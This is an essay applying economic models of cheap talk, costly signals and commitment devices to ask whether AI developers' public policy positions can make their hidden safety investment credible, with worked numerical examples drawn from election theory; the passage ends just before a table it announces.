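# Public policy positions as commitment devices for unobservable safety investment

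## Why safety investment is hard to see and what a public position could add

An AI developer (a company that builds frontier AI models) decides how much to spend on making its models safe. It also decides what public position to take on policy, such as whether governments should impose binding rules on AI companies or slow the whole field down. Outsiders see little of the spending, but the developer tells them its policy position. Economists have asked whether a visible choice can make a hidden one believable. *Information and Strategic Political Polarisation* (Carrillo and Castanheira, 2008) studies this question for elections, where candidates announce policies and also invest in a quality that voters observe only imperfectly. Whether anything similar holds for AI developers is an open question.

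### Why a promise of effort fails

A developer wants an audience of customers, governments, staff or investors to choose it. Suppose the audience is a single customer, who values a model with sound safeguards at 100 and a model without them at 40. A safety effort costs the developer 20 and raises the probability that the safeguards are sound from 0.2 to 0.7. We call this probability the developer's expected quality, or q. The customer pays what it expects the model to be worth, and before paying it sees neither the effort nor the state of the safeguards. The model's expected value to the customer is 82 with the effort (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) and 52 without it (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40). The effort adds 30 in expected value and costs 20, so it is worth making.

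If the developer promises to make the effort and the customer believes it, the customer pays 82. The developer ends up with 62 if it keeps its word and 82 if it does not, and the customer cannot tell the difference. A customer who foresees this will pay only 52. The developer then makes no effort and ends up 10 worse off than if it could have proved that it had made the effort.

This reasoning and the models in later sections rely on two ideas from game theory. The first is backward induction, which means solving a game from its end by working out what the last player will do, then what the player before will do, knowing that the last player's move can be foreseen. Here the customer moves last, and what it pays depends on what it believes about the developer's effort. The developer, moving earlier, knows that its actual effort will not change the payment, so it saves the 20.

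Under rational expectations, the audience's beliefs must match what the developer finds worth doing. A customer may be wrong about a particular model, but cannot keep expecting effort that no developer in that position has a reason to make. Customers therefore expect no effort, and the price settles at 52.

An outside check changes the developer's incentive. Suppose that with probability p (the reveal probability), the customer learns the true state of the safeguards before paying, and then pays 100 if they are good or 40 if they are bad. The effort now earns the developer an extra 30 × p, which covers its cost of 20 only if p exceeds two-thirds. If a test reveals the truth half the time, the effort earns only 15, so the developer still doesn't make it.

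### Hidden effort and hidden type

Economists call the problem in the example moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), following the economist Bengt Holmström, defines it as an incentive problem about costly actions that others observe imperfectly. The paper distinguishes it from adverse selection, where the hidden thing is a characteristic someone has before the dealings begin. A motorist who pays for a brake inspection and cannot tell whether the mechanic took the wheels off faces moral hazard, or hidden effort. Buying a used car from a seller who knows its faults involves adverse selection, or hidden type, because the faults were there before the sale.

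For a developer, type might be how much its leaders care about safety, or how good its researchers are at it. Hidden type and hidden effort call for different remedies. When type is hidden, the audience needs a way to sort developers. Sorting doesn't solve the problem of hidden effort, because a developer whose type is known still needs a reason to make the effort. In the numerical example, the customer already knew the company's type with certainty.

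Safety investment can be too low even when others can see it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a supply chain in which one company provides a model to several competing firms, and those firms know how much the provider has invested before they bargain over its fee. The provider may still invest too little, because the fee does not fully compensate it for the benefits it creates. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. A device that made hidden effort credible would not solve these problems. It can help only with an audience that wants safety and would pay for it.

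### What outsiders can see

Safety investment covers more than research. Tsoy includes collecting and generating training data, as well as additional alignment training, which steers a model away from toxic output, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. Safety investment can also include testing before release, security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), staff time, and the revenue a developer gives up when it delays a release. Each leaves some public trace, but seldom the information an audience would need.

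| Investment | What outsiders can see | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Research and safety training | Papers, blog posts, the released model's behaviour on benchmarks | Computing power and data devoted to safety, unpublished work |
| Testing | Model documentation, summaries of outside evaluators' findings | Full results, how hard the testers pushed the model |
| Security | Stated policies, breaches that become public | Spending on protecting the weights, strength of the defences |
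| Staff time | Names of teams, public resignations | Headcount, hours, requests for resources that managers refuse |
| Delayed releases | The release date and any reason the developer gives | The date it would have chosen without the safety work |

The best recent evidence on what outsiders can see of safety investment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it could not assess spending on the protection of model weights because companies rarely publish it. The institute also surveyed the companies, asking among other things for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team. Z.ai, a Chinese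 developer, answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Headcount is among the easiest of these quantities to measure, so its omission gives little reason to expect that companies will soon disclose the harder ones.

Other surveys find the same pattern. The University of Cambridge report *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of thirty AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Their developers shared plenty about what the agents can do but withheld evidence about safety practices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a recent decline in scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on training data, computing resources and effects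 after release.

Secrecy of this kind can persist even though the developer with the best safeguards has every reason to publish proof of them. In theory, once that developer publishes, the audience thinks less of those who stay silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on down the line. Economists call this unraveling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) treats AI as a possible "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. It notes that unraveling often stops partway in practice, and that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. Third-party verification and mandatory disclosure help only in part.

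Relying on whatever happens to be visible is also risky. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of AI companies' research, and its author warns that even an accurate figure has a doubtful connection to what one wants to know. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) formally models this problem. An AI vendor chooses how open to be to audits and how much to do about actual harm, and a regulator can penalise it only on verifiable evidence. The vendor meets the visible requirement exactly and does too little about the rest. In a worked example where customers find it expensive to switch and there are no independent audits, the vendor's harm reduction is 0.23 against a social optimum of 0.6, and the probability of harm is 0.37 when it could have been zero. The numbers are illustrative, and the model differs somewhat from the opening example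 because customers can see what the vendor does about harm and only the regulator lacks proof. Relying on visible proxies is still risky in both cases.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment devices

A car dealer who says that a used car runs like new is engaging in cheap talk. The claim is free to make and doesn't commit the dealer to anything, so a dealer with a bad car would make it too.

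If the dealer adds a two-year warranty, the buyer learns something about the car's condition, because the warranty is inexpensive for a dealer who knows the car is sound and very expensive for one who knows it is not. This makes the warranty a costly signal, an observable action that is cheaper or more rewarding for good types than for bad ones. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains why the cost is necessary. People cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have an incentive to bluff, and an action that would be too expensive for a bluffer solves this problem.

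A ten-year guarantee serves a different purpose when the roof has not been built yet. It makes the roofer pay for future leaks, which gives even a careless roofer a reason to work carefully. Such a guarantee is a commitment device, a choice that changes one's own later incentives so that a promised action becomes worth taking. The developer in the numerical example could use one. If it owed the customer more than 40 whenever the safeguards later proved unsound, the effort would save it more than 0.5 × 40 = 20 in expected payments, so it would make the effort even if nobody was watching. But somebody would have to establish afterwards that the safeguards were unsound, which is hard when harms are diffuse and delayed, like those the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

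Writers on international relations often use "costly signal" for both the warranty and the guarantee. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. Its examples for AI include public commitments to test models and investments in testing facilities and more interpretable systems. Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish the two functions in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They separate measures that convey information about what the country wants from measures that change what it would later have reason to do. The developer's promise in the opening example fails the strict test of credibility they adopt from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, under which a commitment is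 credible if keeping it will be rational when the time comes.

A single action can serve both purposes, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. An audience that sees a developer do something costly and infers that the developer is safe may be right for either reason, but what happens if circumstances change depends on which reason it is.

### A public position is not a promise

A promise about one's own conduct can work as a commitment device because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Patell and Guest discuss this as "tying hands", where a promise brings a penalty only if it is broken. The penalty also depends on somebody noticing. If the customer in the example discovered a broken promise one time in ten, the developer would give up a saving of 20 only if it expected to lose more than 200 when caught.

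OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team shows how hard it can be to check whether a company is keeping a safety commitment. In July 2023 the company publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. If the sources are right, even the team could not have told at a given time whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and outsiders found out only because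 staff talked after the company had disbanded the team.

A public position is an observable stance on what governments should require or forbid, such as support for binding safety rules, support for a slowdown, or opposition to both. The Future of Life Institute tracks such stances through public statements, responses to consultations, testimony and membership of regulatory coalitions, and it scores them separately from testing and safety frameworks. Unlike a promise, a position leaves the developer nothing to carry out later, out of public view. When a developer testifies in favour of a licensing law, for example, the audience sees the whole act, although it may doubt the developer's sincerity, and the developer may later change its mind or quietly lobby against the law. The testimony also doesn't oblige the developer to do anything inside its own laboratories. Some statements combine a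 position with a promise. When a company declares that it would pause its work if its competitors did, the call for a general pause is a position, and the undertaking to join it is a promise.

So a public position is easy to observe but seems unrelated to hidden safety effort. The institute's reviewers go further and judge stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice.

### Why an unpopular stance might help

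The theory of elections suggests that a company could earn more trust by taking an extreme position, one further from what its audience prefers than a rival's, in either direction. This is more surprising than the idea that safety-minded talk reassures people, because the audience dislikes the position. Customers who want better models soon may dislike a developer's call for a slowdown, and customers who want some regulation may dislike its campaign against all regulation. In both cases they value its product less, and the size of the drop is the position cost, Δ.

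In the opening example, the developer loses 10 because it cannot prove its effort. If a stance with a position cost of 5 somehow made the effort credible, the customer would pay 77. The developer would keep 57 after paying for both the effort and the stance, compared with 52 without the stance. It would be better off with the stance at any position cost below 10.

But the example also gives reason to doubt that the stance commits the developer. With a single developer and a single customer, the stance lowers the price by 5 whether or not the developer makes the effort. Skipping the effort still saves 20, and the customer knows this, so the stance only makes the developer unpopular. For the stance to commit the developer, the loss of popularity would have to change how much the effort is worth to it. That requires something the example lacks, such as a rival the audience can turn to. Alternatively,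 the stance might leave effort unchanged but reveal which developers are already safe, if they find it easier to take.

Carrillo and Castanheira derived their result for two candidates who compete for votes while the press reveals some information about their quality. Applying it to AI developers is a nontrivial inference because an election has one winner, while several developers can sell to the same customers at once.

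## The model in which an extreme position commits a competitor to hidden effort

In an election, unlike in the single-customer example, a candidate has a rival. In the simplest theory of elections, from the economists Duncan Black and Anthony Downs, two candidates who care only about winning both adopt the position of the median voter, who has as many voters to her left as to her right. A candidate who stands anywhere else loses to one who stands there. Carrillo and Castanheira keep these two candidates but let each also invest in quality. This result, the median voter theorem, still holds if the press almost always or almost never reveals quality. At intermediate probabilities, both candidates take positions that the median voter dislikes.

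An unpopular position commits a candidate to high effort because it changes how much the candidate gains from that effort. *Platform Divergence, Political Efficiency, and the Median Voter Theorem*, an earlier version of Carrillo and Castanheira's paper, describes the move away from the median voter as an "implicit commitment to exert high effort".

### Two candidates and one decisive voter

The game has four steps:

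1. Each candidate announces a position, and everybody sees it.
2. Each candidate chooses how much to invest in the quality of his platform. Nobody else sees the investment.
3. With probability p, the press reveals the actual quality of both platforms. Otherwise voters learn nothing about quality.
4. The voters choose.

Quality might mean that the sums in a tax reform add up. A platform is either good or bad, and a candidate invests to set q, the probability that his own is good. This costs him c(q), which climbs more steeply as q rises. His payoff is his probability of winning minus this cost. The two candidates are equally able and have no policy preferences of their own, so the model has hidden effort but no hidden types.

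The median voter decides the result, so a single voter can stand for the electorate. A good platform at the position she prefers is worth 1 to her, and a bad one is worth 0. An extreme position lowers either value by Δ, which lies between 0 and 1. She therefore prefers a good extreme platform to a bad central one, but between platforms of equal quality she prefers the central one. When she is indifferent, she tosses a coin.

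A Belgian case motivates the model. Guy Verhofstadt led the VLD, the Flemish liberal party, into the election of May 1995 with a radical programme of free-market and constitutional reform. Two months earlier, Dewael, Chevalier and colleagues, including Verhofstadt, had proposed in *Voorstel van verklaring tot herziening van de Grondwet* (1995) to open the constitution to revision so that Belgium could hold referendums at its various levels of government. The five signatories argued that 25 years of state reform had not brought institutions closer to citizens. The VLD won 21 of the 150 seats in the Chamber of Representatives, eight fewer than the Flemish Christian Democrats, and stayed in opposition. In 1999 it won 23 seats, one more than the Christian Democrats, and Verhofstadt became prime minister of a coalition of liberals, socialists and greens.

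In the model, a party with an unpopular position can win if voters trust the work behind its programme. The Belgian results are compatible with this but are weak evidence for it, and the case is best taken as an illustration. Verhofstadt had returned to the party leadership in 1997 with a less radical image, so the VLD may simply have moved towards the voters. A scandal over dioxin in animal feed also broke shortly before the 1999 vote and hurt the governing parties. Seat counts do not measure how hard the party worked on its programme.

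### Why the extremist tries harder

In August 2008, the *Economic Journal* printed a one-page erratum (p. 1498) that a library catalogue links to Carrillo and Castanheira's article. The conditions and numbers below follow from the four steps above, so they do not rely on any printed formula that the erratum may have corrected.

Suppose that both candidates stand equally far from the voter, either both at the centre or both at an extreme. If the press reveals quality, a good platform beats a bad one, and equal platforms go to a coin toss. Against a rival with a bad platform, having a good one turns an even chance into certain victory. Against a rival with a good platform, it turns certain defeat into an even chance. Either way a good platform adds one half to the candidate's chance of winning. If the press reveals nothing, his effort gains him nothing, because the voter cannot see it. He therefore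 invests up to the point where the cost of a little more q, written c'(q), equals half the reveal probability:

c'(qS) = p/2

Here qS is the expected quality of each candidate when their positions are equally attractive.

Now let one candidate, the extremist, take the extreme position while the other, the moderate, stays at the centre. A coin toss no longer settles a contest between equal platforms, because the moderate wins it. The extremist can win an informed vote only with a good platform against a bad one, which happens with probability qX(1 − qM), where qX is the extremist's expected quality and qM the moderate's. The extremist and the moderate then invest until, respectively:

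c'(qX) = p(1 − qM)

c'(qM) = p·qX

When the moderate's platform is bad, a good platform changes the extremist's result from certain defeat to certain victory. If good platforms are rare, the probability that the moderate's is bad, 1 − qM, is close to 1, so the extremist's incentive to work is almost twice what it was at the centre. The moderate has less reason to work, because he wins even with a bad platform unless the extremist has a good one. His effort matters only when the extremist's platform is good, so his incentive is weak if that is unlikely.

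In the single-customer example, an unpopular stance did not change the value of effort. In this model it does, because the extremist loses every informed contest between equal platforms. Only a good platform lets him avoid that loss, so a mediocre one is useless to him and he works harder.

The position cost Δ does not appear in any of the three conditions. A stance the voter dislikes only slightly gives the extremist the same incentive as one she dislikes a great deal, because either makes him lose ties. Making the position more unpopular therefore does not strengthen the commitment in this model, and it makes the voter harder to win over.

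The extremist's effort does not always rise with p. A higher reveal probability makes the moderate work harder too, so a good platform wins the extremist fewer contests. Suppose effort is only a small burden, with c(q) = q²/4. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the moderate's expected quality goes from 0.5 to 0.8, while the extremist's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At p = 1, the extremist tries less hard than he would have at the centre.

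### When the uninformed voter trusts the extremist

If the press reveals nothing, the voter still knows both positions, and she can work out how much effort each of them makes worthwhile. She expects a value of qX − Δ from the extremist and qM from the moderate. She therefore votes for the extremist if

qX − qM > Δ

The extremist's extra effort has to benefit her more than his position harms her. Her trust is rational in the sense of the previous section.

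When p is very low, neither candidate has much reason to invest, so both expected qualities are close to zero. The gap between them is smaller than Δ, so the voter picks the moderate and an extreme position loses almost every election. As p rises, the gap widens until it exceeds Δ, and the extremist wins every election in which the press stays silent, which is a large advantage as long as silence is common.

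When p is very high, the press usually reveals both platforms. The voter may still trust the extremist, but that trust helps him only when the press is silent. When the press reveals both platforms, he loses unless his is good and the moderate's is bad. A candidate therefore does better at the centre, where he has an even chance when the platforms are equal. Extreme positions can thus help a candidate only at intermediate values of p, where the voter has enough information to discipline the candidates but must still often vote without seeing the platforms.

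### A worked example

Let the cost of effort be c(q) = αq²/2, where α measures how expensive quality is. The cost of a little more q is then αq. Writing k for p/α, the three conditions have simple solutions:

qS = k/2

qX = k/(1 + k²)

qM = k²/(1 + k²)

The table uses α = 1.5 and Δ = 0.1, so the extreme position lowers the voter's payoff by a tenth of the value of a good platform.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 |
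|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist's expected quality, qX | 0.066 | 0.249 | 0.441 |
| Moderate's expected quality, qM | 0.004 | 0.066 | 0.265 |
| Expected quality with equally attractive positions, qS | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.300 |
| Gap, qX − qM | 0.062 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Uninformed voter's choice | Moderate | Extremist | Extremist |
| Extremist's payoff | 0.003 | 0.646 | 0.246 |
| Moderate's payoff | 0.993 | 0.304 | 0.555 |
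| Each candidate's payoff with equally attractive positions | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.433 |

At p = 0.4, the press stays silent 60% of the time, and the extremist wins for certain. In the other 40%, he wins with probability 0.249 × 0.934, or 0.232. His overall chance of winning is 0.6930, and subtracting 0.0465 for his effort gives a payoff of 0.6465. If he had stayed at the centre against a central rival, his chance of winning would have been even and his payoff 0.487. So if both candidates begin at the centre, either gains by leaving it.

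The candidate who stays moderate then has a payoff of 0.304. He can raise it back to 0.487 by moving to an extreme himself, since the voter is again indifferent between the two positions. Once both are at an extreme, neither gains by returning to the moderate position, because his payoff would fall to 0.304. At p = 0.4, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of positions from which neither candidate can gain by moving alone) has both candidates at an extreme.

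The other columns give different results. At p = 0.1 the voter does not trust the extremist, whose payoff is 0.003, so no candidate leaves the centre. At p = 0.9 she does trust him, but that trust gains him only a tenth of the elections. A candidate's payoff falls from 0.433 to 0.246 if he leaves the centre, and it rises if he returns while his rival stays at an extreme.

The same comparison at every value of p divides the range into four parts. Only central positions are stable below about 0.17, and only extreme positions are stable from there to about 0.63. Between 0.63 and about 0.71, a pair of central positions and a pair of extreme positions are both stable, because each candidate does best by matching the other. Only central positions are stable above 0.71. These results agree with the general finding of Carrillo and Castanheira that candidates move away from the centre at intermediate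 levels of information and meet there at low and high levels.

With this cost function, the gap in expected quality is at most about 0.207 for any p and α. If a position lowers the voter's payoff by more than about a fifth of the value of a good platform, no amount of press scrutiny will make her trust the candidate who takes it. The theory therefore applies only to mildly unpopular positions.

The extremist invests because the press may reveal what he has done, but once he has invested, he hopes it won't. At p = 0.4, he wins every time the press is silent and loses about three times in four when it reports what he did. He still needs the possibility of exposure, because if p were zero he would make no effort, and the voter, knowing this, would have no reason to overlook his position.

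### Who gains from the extreme positions

The commitment works only against a moderate rival, and at p = 0.4 both candidates take extreme positions. Neither then loses the ties, so both make the same effort as they would at the centre. Expected quality is 0.133 whether both are extreme or both are at the centre, but the voter likes the extreme position less, so she is worse off by exactly Δ.

Her expected value in the example can be worked out for each pair of positions at p = 0.4:

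| Positions | When the press reveals quality | When it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both central | 0.249 | 0.133 | 0.180 |
| Both extreme | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| One extreme, one central | 0.276 | 0.149 | 0.200 |

With two extreme candidates, the voter gets less than half of what she would have had from two central ones. Each candidate took an extreme position to gain an advantage over the other, but the advantages cancelled out, so each still has a payoff of 0.487.

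She would be best off with one candidate of each kind. The extremist would then actually make the additional effort, which would help her more than his position and the moderate's lack of effort would hurt her. But the moderate would not stay moderate, because he would gain by taking an extreme position too.

This is a general feature of quadratic costs. The two chances of winning add up to 1, so the candidates' combined payoff is 1 minus their total cost of effort. Both would keep different positions only if each got at least as much as he could by matching his rival, which requires the total cost to be no higher than when they match. But the total is higher with different positions whenever p is below α. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.050 with different positions and 0.027 with matching ones. If p is at or above α, the extremist tries no harder than the moderate, so the uninformed voter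 rejects him and he moves back to the centre.

Other cost functions can keep the candidates at different positions, though this need not help the voter. Suppose that nobody can raise q above 0.2, that p is 0.6, and that costs are otherwise as before. One extremist and one moderate are then a stable pair. The extremist reaches the ceiling of 0.2, as they would have at the centre, but the moderate makes less effort and reaches only 0.08. The voter's expected value is 0.19, compared with 0.30 if both had stayed at the centre.

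Carrillo and Castanheira wrote in the earlier version that divergence sometimes leaves voters better off because the extra quality outweighs the worse positions. In the game described here, this can happen only if just one candidate diverges, since two extreme candidates produce no extra quality. Anyone who uses the model to argue that extreme positions are good for the audience must therefore explain why the rival stays at the centre. Using the model to explain why competitors might take such positions is much easier.

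### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's assumptions fit some contests better than others, and several matter a good deal. The variations below keep α = 1.5, Δ = 0.1 and, unless stated otherwise, p = 0.4.

An extreme position commits the candidate to hard work only if he has to keep it until the vote. Suppose he could return to the centre just before the election and keep his quality. If the voter still expected hard work from him, he would win with probability 0.84 instead of 0.69, so he would move. But a candidate who plans to fight the election from the centre has only a central candidate's reason to invest. The voter can foresee this, so she would not trust him to work hard when he announced the extreme position.

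Rules or pride might prevent such a retreat, but so might quality that is specific to one position. The work of costing a flat tax, for example, is of no use to a candidate who drops the flat tax. If the extremist's work is worthless at the centre, moving there would leave him with a platform that is certainly bad and reduce his chance of winning from 0.69 to 0.19, so he stays at the extreme. A talented staff would not keep him there, because it is useful in any position.

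This is a serious problem in applying the model to AI developers. A developer that stops supporting a licensing law keeps its safeguards, test results and safety researchers. Their quality does not depend on the developer's public position, whereas the quality of a tax plan is specific to that plan. For the commitment to work, something else would have to make the position hard to abandon, at least until customers or governments have chosen.

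The voter must also value quality at the extreme position. In the model, quality is worth the same to her wherever the candidate stands, but people may not care much whether a policy they dislike is well designed. In the example, the uninformed voter still picks the extremist as long as quality is worth at least 67% as much to her at the extreme position as at the centre.

Part of the extremist's advantage comes from the moderate seeing his rival's position before choosing his own effort. When the rival goes to an extreme, a central candidate's expected quality falls from 0.133 to 0.066 because he knows he will win ties. If both candidates had to choose position and effort at the same time, the moderate could not reduce his effort in this way. A candidate who left the centre would then choose an expected quality of 0.231 against his rival's 0.133. This gap of 0.098 is just too small to offset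 the 0.1 disadvantage of an extreme position, so both candidates would stay at the centre. Extreme positions would become worthwhile only at a reveal probability of about 0.41, compared with 0.17 under the original timing.

If candidates invest first and announce their positions afterwards, a position cannot influence their effort, though it may signal that effort.

The result depends on having only two competitors. If a second moderate enters, the extremist wins an informed vote only if his platform is good and both of the others are bad, which weakens his incentive to make an effort. The moderates work harder because each now has to beat the other. The extremist's expected quality falls to 0.191 and that of each moderate rises to 0.155. The gap of 0.036 is far below Δ, so the uninformed voter prefers a moderate. The gap never rises above about 0.044, whatever the reveal probability. An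 extreme position could still win her trust if it lowered her payoff by less than that, but the range of such positions is narrow.

Several companies build frontier AI models, so this variation is closer to their situation than the original contest between two candidates. It also suggests that competition among the moderates can encourage the hidden effort that the extremist's commitment was supposed to produce. Each moderate's expected quality is higher than in a contest between two central candidates, although nobody has more reason to trust the extremist.

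**Learning about both candidates or neither.** In the model, the press reveals either both platforms or neither. Suppose it instead investigates each candidate separately, with a 0.4 probability of success in each case. The moderate then risks being the only one exposed. If his platform turns out to be bad and the voter knows nothing about the extremist's, she will choose the extremist. The moderate therefore works much harder, which raises his expected quality from 0.066 to 0.186. The extremist's hardly changes, at 0.247. The remaining gap of 0.060 is too small for the uninformed voter to choose the extremist. With these costs, leaving the centre while the rival stays there does not benefit a candidate at any probability of success.

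So the commitment depends on how information arrives as well as how much arrives. Carrillo and Castanheira also let a profit-seeking press decide how much to collect, but the information still concerns both candidates at once.

The example gives each candidate only one alternative to the centre. If they could choose any distance, each would want to stand slightly further out than his rival, because even a tiny difference would make him the candidate who loses ties and whom the uninformed voter therefore trusts. Both would keep moving outwards. But once both were more than 0.183 away from the voter, either could return to the centre and win her uninformed vote as well as the ties. His rival would then want to follow him, and both would start moving outwards again. No pair of positions would be stable, so the outcome with both candidates at an extreme requires some limit on how far they can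 go.

Ties also matter because every platform in the model is either good or bad. When good platforms are rare, the most common contest is between two bad ones, and the extremist has a strong incentive to make an effort because he loses all of these. With many grades of quality, exact ties would be unusual. A slightly unpopular position would then decide few informed votes, and taking one might not nearly double the reward for effort.

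## When an extreme position lowers effort, and when it reveals a type

Carrillo and Castanheira's extremist works harder than a moderate because a mediocre platform is useless to him. *Elections with Platform and Valence Competition* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) reaches the opposite result, although its candidates also care only about winning and choose positions before deciding how much to invest. The further apart these candidates stand, the less either gains by investing, so they move apart to avoid a contest in which both invest heavily. An unusual position could therefore be a reason to trust a competitor less.

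### Moving apart to compete less

Political scientists use the word valence for anything about a candidate that all voters like, such as competence or a familiar name. In this model candidates buy valence, for example by spending on a campaign. The voter sees how much each has bought, but the candidates do not know exactly which policy she prefers when they make their choices.

Suppose one candidate stands at −d and the other at +d, and the voter's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from the one she prefers, x. If the left candidate leads by v in valence, she is indifferent between the two when

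v − (x + d)² = −(x − d)²

The squares cancel and leave v = 4dx, so the indifferent voter stands at

x = v/(4d)

With no valence lead, the left candidate wins if the voter is to the left of 0. A lead of 0.4 moves this boundary to 0.2 when d is 0.5, but only to 0.1 when d is 1. Doubling d halves the distance a given lead moves the boundary, because the lead must outweigh a stronger objection to his policy from a voter on the right.

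If the voter's preferred policy is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width γ, each additional unit of valence raises a candidate's chance of winning by 1/(4dγ), until he is certain to win. If he values victory at B and the effort needed for each unit lowers his payoff by 1, he will make no effort when 4dγ exceeds B.

When both candidates take the same position, the slightest lead guarantees a win. The contest is then like an auction in which the loser also has to pay his bid. Each candidate picks his spending at random between 0 and B, and on average he spends everything he expects to gain. With γ = 1 and B = 4, for instance, each spends 2 on average for an even chance of a prize worth 4. In one equilibrium with the same numbers, the candidates take positions at −0.5 and 0.5 instead. They then spend 2 in total rather than 4, so each is 1 better off.

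Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita compare this to companies that differentiate their products to avoid competing on price. The comparison carries over fairly easily to AI developers, because the formula works just as well for many customers with different views as for one voter whose views are uncertain. If one developer campaigns for a slowdown and its rival campaigns against all regulation, each may attract customers who would stay even if its safeguards became a little worse. Both would then have less reason to invest in safeguards.

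### Why the two models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the candidates know about the median voter. Suppose two candidates of equal quality take positions at 0 and 0.1. If everybody knows that the voter prefers 0, the candidate at 0.1 always loses, so he needs higher quality to win. If her preferred policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, he wins 45% of the time, so he can win without it.

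Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita also solve a version in which everyone knows the voter's preferred policy and the uncertainty comes from a late, random swing in one candidate's popularity. The distance between the candidates' platforms then has no effect on the return to valence, and both candidates adopt the policy the voter prefers.

Hiding valence does not by itself reverse the result. If the press revealed valence only with probability p, the return on valence would be p times as large and would still fall as the candidates moved apart. But hiding valence does give the voter a reason to draw inferences from positions. When she can see valence, she does not need to trust the candidates, so they cannot earn her trust by taking unpopular positions.

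Carrillo and Castanheira also treat a platform's quality as either good or bad, whereas valence in the other model can take any value. Suppose the median voter's preference is known and quality is hidden, but quality now equals whatever a candidate spends. To win an informed vote, the extremist must outspend the moderate by more than the position cost, Δ. Let pB, the prize multiplied by the reveal probability, be 1, and let Δ be 0.1. Both candidates randomize, and the extremist spends 0.495 on average against the moderate's 0.405. The gap is 0.09, slightly less than Δ. With these costs the gap is always Δ(1 − Δ/pB), which is below Δ, so an uninformed voter never prefers the extremist. The extremist also spends slightly less on average than the 0.5 he would have spent at the centre.

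An extreme position is therefore more likely to work as a commitment if the audience sees only coarse results about quality, such as whether a developer passed or failed a test. An audience that compares detailed scores is closer to the one in Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model.

Checking whether competitors with more extreme positions invest more can't distinguish the models, because both are compatible with a positive correlation. In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's model, when the prize becomes more valuable, candidates tend to invest more and also to move further apart. Moving apart limits the increase in investment but doesn't eliminate it.

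Later models of campaign spending fall between the two. *Technological change, campaign spending and polarization* (Balart, Casas and Troumpounis, 2022) finds that more effective advertising always increases polarization and may also increase spending. *Mobilization with polarization and campaign spending* (Balart, Casas and colleagues, 2025) divides voters into ideological ones, who ignore campaigns, and impressionable ones, who do not. The ideological share grows as the parties move apart. If a quarter of voters would be ideological even when the parties were identical, widening the gap between the parties from 50% to 70% of the policy range shrinks the impressionable group from 37.5% of voters to 22.5%, so the parties spend less. But when the parties choose their own positions, spending first rises with polarization and then falls.

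Candidates who want a particular policy behave differently from those who only want to win. Hirsch (2023), in *Polarization and Campaign Spending in Elections*, finds that when candidates care about policy, their spending and polarization rise together, because they spend to gain support for extreme platforms. Hirsch (2024), in *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism*, extends the idea to people who draft policies for a decision-maker. The more extreme of two drafters tends to produce the better draft, and the decision-maker gains from it despite its extremism.

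Suppose a single drafter faces a decision-maker who can reject his proposal and have her preferred policy with no quality added. He must supply enough quality to compensate her for the distance between his policy and hers, and the quality she requires rises with the square of that distance. A drafter whose ideal policy is twice as far from hers moves the policy twice as far and supplies four times the quality.

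An extreme position and hard work can go together in this way without any commitment problem. However, the work improves the quality of the policy. An AI developer that really wants a licensing law has a reason to pay for a well-drafted bill, but wanting the law doesn't give it a reason to test its own models more carefully.

### When a stance reveals a type

A stance might leave effort unchanged and still help the audience recognize developers that were already careful. Michael Spence explained what this requires in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can see an applicant's education but not her productivity. Education separates productive applicants from the rest only if an extra year of it is less of a burden for the productive ones. Economists call this the single-crossing condition because, if you draw curves through the combinations of wage and education that each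 type finds equally attractive, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once.

Unpopularity alone does not meet the condition. Suppose two developers have safeguards that are sound with probability 0.7 and 0.2, and neither can change this. As in the opening example, a customer who knew which was which would pay the careful developer 82 and the careless one 52. A stance with a position cost of 5 lowers both prices by 5. If customers treated the stance as proof of care, the careless developer would adopt it too, since it would then receive 77 instead of 52, and customers would soon be unable to use the stance to tell the two apart.

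Support for a strict law could better reveal which developers are careful, because a careless developer would have more to change if the law passed. Suppose compliance would cost the careful developer 50 and the careless one 400. The table shows what each would earn by supporting the law if customers treated that support as proof of care. Either can earn 52 by keeping quiet.

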